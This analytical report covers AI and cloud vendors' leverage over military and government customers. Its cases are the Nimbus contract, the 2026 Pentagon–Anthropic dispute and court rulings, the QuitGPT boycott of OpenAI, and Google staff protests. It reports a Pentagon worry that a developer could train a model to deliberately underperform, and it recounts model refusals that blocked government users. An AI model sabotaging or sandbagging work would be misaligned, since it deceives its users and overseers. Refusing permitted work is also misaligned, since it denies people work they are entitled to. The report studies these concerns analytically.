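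Israeli officials had expected protests and feared that pressure from employees or shareholders might make the companies "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it. The concession rule describes this calculation, and the penalties change its result by adding a large cost to giving in.

The contract also requires Google to signal Israel if a foreign court orders it to hand over Israeli data and keep the order secret. The signal is a payment to Israel based on the dialling code of the court's country, so Google would pay 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). Former American prosecutors told the Guardian that such a signal might break the secrecy order. Google and Amazon deny evading their legal obligations, and neither answered when asked whether it had ever sent such a signal.

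Google also disputes the wider account. It says its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus, and in 2024 it said the contract was "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads", as KQED reported. But one of its lawyers had warned before the deal that Google would have to accept non-negotiable terms favourable to the government, according to an email leaked to The Intercept. Israeli security sources told +972 that the army has made extensive use of the data centres built for Nimbus. The leaked contract and the lawyer's email are better evidence than a press statement, though the full contract remains secret.

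Outside campaigners have had no more success than the staff. EFF's *Google and Amazon* (2026) reports that Amazon ignored the group's letters about Nimbus, while Google promised a reply for more than a year but gave no meaningful one.

### Terms of use as a point of leverage

A protest over a particular use is easier to win when the vendor has already forbidden that use, can find out about it and has the right to stop it. Microsoft had forbidden the use and had the right to suspend its cloud services, though not software on the army's own computers. It learned of the use from outsiders. Google and Amazon also have rules, but under the Nimbus contract they apparently gave up the right to enforce them against Israel. Better evidence of abuse would therefore embarrass them without giving them an easy way to respond.

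Contract terms also affect which vendor wins the business. The Wire reports that Google and Amazon won the Nimbus contract over Microsoft partly because they accepted Israel's conditions. A client that expects criticism can choose the supplier least able to act on it, and Microsoft's decision gives other governments a reason to do so. Berger expects that security agencies may avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if companies cut them off often. Each use of a suspension clause could then make it harder for vendors to get such clauses in later contracts.

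Berger supports a role for companies here because courts tend to defer to governments on national security and few officials will question a programme meant to prevent an attack. But he doubts that companies are well placed to judge. If Microsoft won't host a surveillance archive, it is unclear whether the company should also worry about an intelligence unit that analyses the same recordings in Excel. He suggests clearer published policies and possibly some legal supervision of how vendors use this power, though he warns that lawmakers may restrict that power too hastily.

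Staff and shareholders probably have the most influence over such a contract before the company signs it, when refusing costs only the expected profit. After that, they may have to wait for the renewal, which for Nimbus should come around 2028, at the end of its initial seven-year term.

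## What happened when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic over its limits on use?

The Pentagon dropped Anthropic in 2026 because the company would not remove two limits on how the military could use Claude, its family of AI models. The Pentagon wanted every AI developer to give it the kind of freedom that Israel reportedly has under the Nimbus contract. The government then tried to stop federal agencies and military contractors from dealing with Anthropic, a step no ordinary customer could take. By December 2026, one court had blocked most of those measures and another had upheld the rest.

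### The two refusals

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history of the dispute, most of which neither side contests. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human deciding to.

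The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits on use at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted an "any lawful purpose" clause, which lets a government use a model for anything the law permits, without limits set by the vendor. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put the clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

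Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from military contracts on national security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

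Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

### Why the Pentagon wanted no exceptions

Commanders have to know that a tool will work when they need it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing an incoming attack would hardly have time to wait for the company to decide.

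The Pentagon also argued that elected leaders, not company executives, should decide how the country fights. Its uses of AI already have to be lawful, and it has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the two purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On this view, Anthropic's limits prevented nothing the Pentagon wanted to do. But accepting them would have conceded that a vendor may veto military decisions, and the next vendor's limits might cover something the Pentagon does intend to do.

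Michael also worried about future versions of Claude. A developer that disapproved of its customer's work could train a later version to perform badly, and the Pentagon's tests might miss it because nobody can fully inspect how a large AI model will behave. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

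The worry about reliability is serious, but the two limits were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. An officer who broke the contract in an emergency would have faced a legal dispute, but Claude would have kept working.

Refusals that developers train into a model are a harder problem for Anthropic, because those do stop the work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. An "any lawful purpose" clause wouldn't remove such refusals by itself, since it changes only the contract.

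### Why Anthropic kept its limits

Anthropic argued that a supplier may decline to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe or wrong, and that it knew Claude's weaknesses better than the Pentagon did. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail. He said he was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

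Better models could weaken Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, and testing could show when they had. Its objection to surveillance is that "lawful" is too low a standard while the law lags behind the technology. Only Congress or the courts could remove that objection, however much the models improve.

The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use, which supports Anthropic's case as much as its own. If that was true, accepting the limits would have barely restricted the military in practice. But by then Hegseth had made the clause a general rule, and an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other developers to ask for their own.

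If the dispute had ended with Anthropic refusing and the Pentagon buying from another company, both sides could have been within their rights. Both accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. They went to court over what the government did besides dropping Anthropic.

### One label under two laws

Hegseth used two statutes. One, which Congress enacted after worries in 2010 about foreign-made technology, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives several officials a similar power. The government had used the 2018 power only once before, against the Swiss cybersecurity firm Acronis in September 2025, according to Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Challenges DoW's Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

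Anthropic had to file in two courts because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. It brought its other claims in San Francisco.

| Measure | What it barred | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | Blocked in San Francisco |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any business between Anthropic and a military contractor | Blocked in San Francisco |
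| Designation under the older provision | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Struck down in San Francisco |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, including through contractors | Upheld in Washington; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The two orders had the widest scope. Judge Rita Lin gave examples in March in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Under the orders, the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company with a Claude-powered customer service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor.

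Government lawyers retreated from this position in court, accepting that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they also said that the older provision did not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. But companies had already begun reviewing their dealings with Anthropic because of Hegseth's post.

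### The San Francisco judgment

On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing before imposing the measures.

Her main evidence of the motive was the government's own words. When Hegseth announced the designation, he attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology". One business day later, Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying it, in which he complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

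The government replied that it would have judged the risk to be the same if Anthropic had refused silently. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and the designation came only after the company rejected the clause. This is a reasonable point. Amodei refused publicly, and both the deadline and the punishment came the next day, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the government was punishing the speech or the refusal.

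The breadth of the ban is better evidence that it was meant as punishment. Banning Anthropic from an arts agency's website does nothing to protect a weapons system, and a customer who merely disliked the contract terms would have had no reason to do it.

The government's security argument also narrowed during the lawsuit. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it didn't have the access to do this, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The older provision defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not meet that definition. She also found no record that Hegseth had considered milder measures, as the law requires.

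Officials did not behave as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model. News outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defence Department, had begun using it.

Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. Her order also left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government said it would appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

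### The Washington ruling

The Washington court was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during a war.

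On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a risk the law covers. The majority cited Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation overseas, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Katsas also raised the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

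The majority found no retaliation. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. It also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

The courts differed partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin was judging orders that covered the whole government and the private dealings of every military contractor, while the Washington judges were reviewing a ban limited to the Pentagon's own systems and contracts, which a buyer has a much better claim to control. But the courts also disagreed about the motive, even though the dispute was the same.

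The majority's concern about refusals is stronger than the sabotage theory that the government abandoned in San Francisco, because a refusal can happen without bad intent. But the same concern applies to any model trained to refuse some requests, and the government had accepted in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI models.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that an American company now has less protection than an alleged foreign terrorist organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

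In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided when he wrote on 20 November.

### What the designation cost Anthropic

In the San Francisco record, Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Lin's injunction stopped most of the measures after four weeks. Reuters reported that the company says it has already lost billions.

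The losses documented in that record are smaller. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched from Claude to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the designation. It is unclear how many government contracts ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers argued in San Francisco that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

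Anthropic's other business seems to have held up. The government cited April and June news reports of growing revenue and a higher valuation as proof that the designation had done little harm. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. Claude had also gained downloads from people who objected to OpenAI's Pentagon contract. Anthropic could evidently afford to refuse while the injunction lasted, but its growth doesn't show what would have happened if contractors had obeyed Hegseth's order all year.

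The concession rule helps show where the pressure came from. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss in 2026 was at least 20 times that. Most of that loss would have come from other customers whom the government was ordering or frightening away. A large company might accept the loss of the Pentagon's own business to keep its principles, but losing billions could have forced it to give in.

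Anthropic conceded more before the Pentagon left than afterwards. During negotiations, it agreed to drop most of its restrictions, as Hirschman would expect when a customer complains and can credibly leave. Punishing Anthropic did not get the Pentagon any further concessions on the two remaining limits.

### Why rivals made the refusal less effective

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Google also took Pentagon work in 2026 despite protests from its employees. Hegseth's January order had made the "any lawful purpose" clause a condition of new Pentagon AI contracts, so every developer that wanted this work had to decide whether to accept the clause.

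A vendor that refuses a client's terms alone loses the sale but deprives the client of little. In an invented example, four developers each earn $100 million a year from a military client. If one refuses a new clause, it loses its $100 million and the other three can share the work. If all four refuse, the client must give up either the clause or the technology. A refusal therefore puts far more pressure on the client if the other developers also refuse, but each can win business by accepting when a competitor refuses.

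Claude may have been harder to replace than this example implies. Hegseth's praise for it, and the government's interest in Mythos weeks after the ban, suggest that rivals could not match everything Anthropic offered. If so, the Pentagon lost some capability by leaving. But it could still use other models under terms that would permit the two uses Anthropic had refused, so Anthropic's limits restricted little beyond what the military did with Claude.

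Although rivals OpenAI and Google had contracts with the Pentagon, some of their employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Trade associations representing technology companies and government contractors also filed in support, but they were mainly worried that the government could punish their own members without warning.

### A buyer that can also punish

An ordinary customer can withdraw only its own money, but the US government could also tell other customers to leave Anthropic, and it threatened to compel the company to keep supplying it. The supply chain laws gave the Pentagon a power comparable to the Entity List over an American company, and it used that power because it considered Anthropic's limits on use too strict.

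The Washington ruling makes that threat more credible to other vendors. If a developer sees, hypothetically, a one-in-ten chance that refusing a clause will cost it $2 billion, the expected loss is $200 million, twice the yearly value of Anthropic's agreement. A cautious company would accept the clause or not bid for the work. The trade associations' fears suggest that companies have begun to make this kind of estimate. A rehearing decided in Anthropic's favor would lower the chance they assign to such a loss.

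Anthropic's limits would have given Americans only weak protection from surveillance even if the company had kept its contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have learned of a breach only from a leak, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. The "any lawful purpose" clause removes even that contractual promise, so protection depends on what the law forbids and on whether anyone outside the Pentagon can check that it complies. A statute limiting AI surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, but the government would have to enforce it while also being the customer.

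## Did the ChatGPT boycott change OpenAI's Pentagon contract?

OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract three days after announcing it, while Americans were deleting the ChatGPT app at several times the usual rate. The amendment tightened the wording on surveillance of Americans but still let the military use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI kept the Pentagon as a client. Users probably made the company act faster, but the new wording addresses the legal criticism of the contract more closely than it does the boycotters' demands.

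### From political donations to the Pentagon

The boycott began before the contract existed. In January 2026 public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. A loose coalition of activists responded with QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The organisers promised on an early version of their website to stop once OpenAI's executives committed to ending all donations to Trump, the Republicans and a technology industry fund.

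The organisers soon added immigration enforcement to their complaints. ICE staff had used a screening tool powered by ChatGPT, and the historian Rutger Bregman cited this as a reason to cancel in a Guardian article, which Transcend's *Quit ChatGPT* reprints. By the time OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on 27 February, the campaign had a website, a pledge form and some press coverage, but it had collected only about 17,000 pledges, according to early reports.

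The deal gave the boycott a much larger audience. Anthropic had just lost its government work for refusing to drop two limits on military use, and OpenAI took on similar work the same day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told employees that the timing "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

### What the headline figures measured

Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reported QuitGPT's claim of more than 1.5 million participants on 2 March, and the campaign raised the figure to 2.5 million the same week. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the 2.5 million included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or only shared news of the boycott. The total therefore can't be compared with the 17,000 early pledges, which came from people who said they had cancelled or would.

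Nobody outside the campaign knows how many of the 2.5 million cancelled. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported that 1.5 million had given up paid subscriptions, citing the campaign's website. Farrant had given the same number a few days earlier for every kind of participation, so the subscription figure may be a mix-up. By June the organisers were claiming four million, based on signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. At least one sympathetic writer then described all four million as cancellations.

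The most quoted figure, a 295 percent jump in uninstalls, comes from the app-data firm Sensor Tower. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) compares US uninstalls on Saturday 28 February with those on the Friday, so nearly four times as many people removed the app on the Saturday. The daily change had averaged 9 percent over the previous month. The four-day average, a better guide than a single day, was three times the level of the previous 30 days.

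The number of uninstalls behind these percentages has not been published. Removing the app also doesn't close an account or cancel a subscription, and users can still use ChatGPT in a web browser. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 percent on the Saturday and another 5 percent on the Sunday, but they were only 2 percent below the previous week, which suggests that much of the drop was the usual weekend decline.

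Claude reached first place in the US Apple App Store on the same Saturday, but that ranking reflects recent downloads, not total use. On 2 March more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time, yet ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large. Much of Claude's climb came before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, as the app went from 124th on 28 January to the twenties by 22 February.

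### The boycott beside OpenAI's business

ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so 2.5 million people were less than 0.3 percent of them. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) puts the number of paying subscribers at roughly 50 million and OpenAI's 2026 revenue target at about $30 billion. Alberto then supposes that 10 million people leave, far more than the campaign claimed, and that 5 percent of them had been paying. OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions and about $10 million a month, or $120 million a year, which is 0.4 percent of the target.

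The Pentagon contract was also small, so its value is closer to that of the lost subscriptions than it looks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) traces the deal to a one-year contract from June 2025 worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI has published no price for the classified work it added in February. On Alberto's figures, the lost subscription revenue would reach $200 million after 20 months. If 1.5 million subscribers really had cancelled, at $20 a month each, it would take less than seven months.

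The concession rule, which weighs lost customers against the profit from the contested sale, gives no clear answer here. The answer depends on how many subscribers left and for how long, and Altman could hardly have known either over one weekend. He could also make a much smaller concession than giving up the contract. The Pentagon said it had no wish to spy on Americans, so neither side would lose much by adding a clause that forbade it.

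Alberto also asks how many people it would take to topple ChatGPT. He borrows an experiment by the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues, who had groups of about 20 people settle on a shared convention and then planted participants to push for a different one. Everyone switched when the planted participants made up a quarter of the group, but smaller minorities changed nothing. A quarter of ChatGPT's users would be 225 million people. Alberto concedes that people may abandon a product more readily than a social norm. A boycott also doesn't need to destroy a firm to win a concession. King found that harming a firm's reputation can be enough, and that takes far fewer people.

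Supporters and sceptics disagreed about how easily people could leave ChatGPT. Bregman, whom Alberto quotes, argued that QuitGPT resembled the Nestlé and Bud Light boycotts because it had one clear target and plenty of good alternatives. Nestlé is a poor example because it took governments to change that company's marketing. MediaPost's commentator thought that most consumers didn't understand AI products and had nowhere else to go. Claude's downloads are evidence against the claim that they had nowhere else to go.

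### A fall in market share that began earlier

ChatGPT was losing market share in the United States long before the Pentagon contract. The data firm Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT's share of the US chatbot app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, Fortune (2026) reported in early February. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok gained most of that share.

The monthly figures show little sign that the boycott sped up the decline. The share fell by an average of two points a month during 2025. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) put it at 42 percent in February, and Apptopia's May brief put it at 38.1 percent in April, again a drop of about two points a month.

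Claude's share rose 11.6 points, from 1.5 percent in January to 13.1 percent in April, while ChatGPT's fell by 7.2, so the other apps must together have lost the remaining 4.4. Many new Claude users also kept ChatGPT. According to Apptopia's June brief, 65.8 percent of Claude's users were also using ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3 percent in January, and Claude was "not stealing consumers" from it on mobile phones.

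Estimates of ChatGPT's market share vary widely because research firms measure different things. In *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, Hale (2026) reported in June that the worldwide share had fallen below half. Sensor Tower's data dated that drop to March. Apptopia's figure for the United States was already below half in January. Counts of visits instead of users put ChatGPT's share above 80 percent.

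### Whether the leavers stayed away

None of these firms tracked the boycotters themselves, so the evidence about them is indirect. Sensor Tower found that uninstalls were 413 percent above the previous year's level in March and 132 percent above it in April, according to a Verge report reproduced by techyes (2026). But ChatGPT also had 78 percent more monthly users in April than a year before, so uninstalls per user were only about 30 percent higher.

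People who tried Claude cut back somewhat on ChatGPT. Apptopia's July brief compared how long people spent in one chatbot during the 30 days before and after they downloaded another. In three of the four pairings, they spent more time in the original app after the download. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT. As a group, they still used ChatGPT, and the comparison includes people who had never heard of the boycott.

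Paying customers matter most to OpenAI, and some of the growth in Claude's paid business lasted. The analysis firm Indagari studied card payments by about 28 million US consumers and found that the number of paying Claude customers rose by roughly 75 percent between January and mid-May and kept growing after a spike in March, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Politics was only one possible reason, since Frommer (2026), in *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI*, dates the upturn to around the end of 2025, before the dispute became public. In March, OpenAI still had about five times as many paid accounts as Claude.

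Claude's surge then faded on phones. By August its US daily users were 12.4 percent below their June peak, and downloads were 57 percent below their March high, according to Apptopia's September brief. These declines don't prove that boycotters went back to ChatGPT, because US use of most chatbot apps was falling that summer. The drop in downloads shows that the March rush of new users was temporary.

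ChatGPT's worldwide growth resumed. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that visits to its site and app were largely flat from July 2025 to June 2026, then rose to a record of about 61 billion in September. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion by November, a third more than when the boycott took off. Even if no boycotter returned, OpenAI had gained many times as many users as the boycott took away.

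### The contract before and after

OpenAI published extracts from the contract on 28 February and new wording on 2 March, both in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Subject | Published on 28 February | Published on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and safety protocols | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
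| Data bought from companies | No mention | The ban covers deliberate tracking of Americans with bought personal data |
| Intelligence agencies | Must follow listed laws and directives when handling private information | The Pentagon affirms that agencies such as the NSA will not use the service without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI will not direct them independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |

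The most useful addition concerns data bought from brokers, who sell records of where phones have been, which websites people visit and how they spend their money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that the earlier wording covered only "private information", which would have left those records available. An AI model could combine them into a detailed picture of a person's life, and Anthropic thought existing law had failed to anticipate that kind of surveillance.

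The new clause still has gaps, and readers disagreed about how a court would interpret it. It begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which could mean that the Pentagon must obey those laws and also refrain from domestic surveillance, or that the clause bans only surveillance the laws already forbid. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" cause a similar problem. If analysts searched a million bought phone records for a foreign agent, and most of the phones belonged to Americans, the Pentagon could argue that it never set out to monitor those Americans.

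OpenAI's wording on weapons did not change. It bars the model from directing an autonomous weapon only where a rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules. OpenAI says later changes to laws and policies can't loosen the contract because it refers to them as they stand today. The contract supports this most clearly for the one Pentagon directive it cites by date, which concerns testing. Its general reference to "Department policy" has no date.

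OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the models. It runs them in the cloud, keeps control of the software that screens requests, and has security-cleared engineers working with the government. It says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon, which the contract doesn't provide. These are advantages over Anthropic's arrangement because OpenAI could in principle discover a breach itself.

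Outsiders can't check any of this, because the work is classified and OpenAI has published only extracts. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's changing explanations raised further doubts about how far it would comply with the government. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said the contract simply permitted "all lawful use". If Lewin's reading prevails inside the government, the additions may restrict very little.

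If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI says it could end the contract. Using that right would be risky after what happened to Anthropic.

It is also unclear when the new wording took effect. Axios reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on it but not formally signed it. In its account, OpenAI says the two sides "worked together to add" the language but doesn't mention a signature.

### Users, staff, critics and a rival

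The Decoder concluded that employees who questioned the deal and users who cancelled together got OpenAI's attention. Both groups acted over the same weekend, so the dates can't separate their effects. The details of the amendment are more helpful for that.

QuitGPT had asked OpenAI's executives to stop funding Trump and had condemned the company's links to immigration enforcement, but the amendment addressed neither issue. It dealt with the contract's loophole for bought data, a technical flaw that could be found only by reading the text closely. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said it had become clear over the weekend that the original language left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable lawful surveillance. His account suggests that the legal critics determined what changed.

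OpenAI's staff had an obvious way to influence Altman. He explained the amendment in an internal post before sharing it publicly, and, according to Townhall, almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter as the dispute unfolded. Staff who object to military work can leave for a competitor, and the competitor here was hiring and had just refused the terms they disliked. But there is no public sign that resignations had begun to hurt OpenAI by 2 March.

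Three days of cancellations could hardly have affected OpenAI's income either. But Altman could see a surge of one-star reviews, Claude at the top of the App Store and thousands of questions on X, some of which he tried to answer himself. If users influenced him, they did so through publicity.

Anthropic's refusal made that publicity more damaging. OpenAI had announced that its contract protected the same two principles and contained more safeguards than Anthropic's had. Anyone could compare that claim with the published text, and a company finds it hard to dismiss a complaint based on its own stated rules, as Microsoft had discovered. Disappointed customers could also switch to Claude in a few minutes, and Anthropic had recently made it easier to import saved information from other chatbots.

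The Pentagon's willingness to agree mattered as much as any of these pressures. Altman approached Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, and the two sides settled on new wording within days. A Pentagon official told Axios that the addition proved the quarrel with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance'". The amendment forbade something the Pentagon said it would not do, and OpenAI had already accepted the general clause. The Pentagon might have refused the same request if OpenAI had made it a condition of signing.

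### A change of wording or a win for the boycott

There is a reasonable case that the boycott worked. OpenAI went back to the Pentagon, its new client, within three days and obtained a stricter promise. The promise covers bought data, which current law largely doesn't restrict, and gives employees a specific commitment to cite if they see a breach. Without the public anger, OpenAI would have had less reason to reopen a contract it had just called the safest of its kind.

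The sceptics' case is stronger. OpenAI kept the contract, the general permission and the weapons clause. It conceded new terms of use, which outsiders can't see it enforce, and gave up no income. The amendment met none of QuitGPT's original demands. The best estimate is that users helped to bring forward a change that staff and legal critics had defined, and that the Pentagon accepted because the change required little of it.

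The ChatGPT boycott does not seem to have pushed Google to seek stricter terms in its own contract. About two months later, Google accepted looser Pentagon terms than OpenAI's amended ones, and consumers reacted far less. Gemini's daily users in the United States rose every month through May, according to Apptopia's June brief. Consumers may have reacted less because no rival was punished on the day of Google's deal and QuitGPT had spent months targeting a different company. Gemini also comes built into Android phones and Google Search, so avoiding it takes more effort than deleting one app.

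## Why did staff protest end Google's Pentagon work in 2018 and fail in 2026?

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees objected to a small Pentagon contract, and the company let it lapse. In April 2026 about 600 employees sent a letter objecting to a much broader contract, which Google signed the same day. By then Google's managers had spent years rebuilding its military business, and they could supply a finished AI model without much help from the people who objected. The government's punishment of Anthropic gave them another reason to sign, but Google had changed its policy before that.

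### Project Maven and the 2018 pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to detect objects in drone video. Google's part in it became public in March 2018, and 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April, according to Belfield. The number of signatories reached roughly 4,000, and at least 12 people resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, which expired in March 2019.

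At the same time, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". In October the company withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

The 2018 protest is one of the clearest cases of staff changing what a vendor sells, because Google conceded within three months and had no obvious commercial reason to do so. But Palantir took over Google's work on Maven, and the Pentagon has since made Maven a core military system with funding for several years.

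Google could give up Maven cheaply because the contract was worth only a few million dollars. The JEDI contract was much larger, but Google may have expected to lose it, since it said at the time that it lacked the government certifications for part of the work. A company with, say, a one-in-ten chance of winning a contract gives up, on average, only a tenth of the contract's value by withdrawing its bid.

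Some organisers already doubted that they could keep winning this way. In August 2018 staff learned of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and wrote another open letter. Two of the employees circulating it warned that fighting each dubious project in turn was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

### How Google returned to military work

In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. By March 2026 Google was supplying Gemini, its family of AI models, to the Pentagon's three million personnel for unclassified work.

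DeepMind's researchers had extra reason to object because of the lab's earlier promises, which former DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Hassabis has said that the 2014 agreement to sell the lab to Google ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018 the lab also pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

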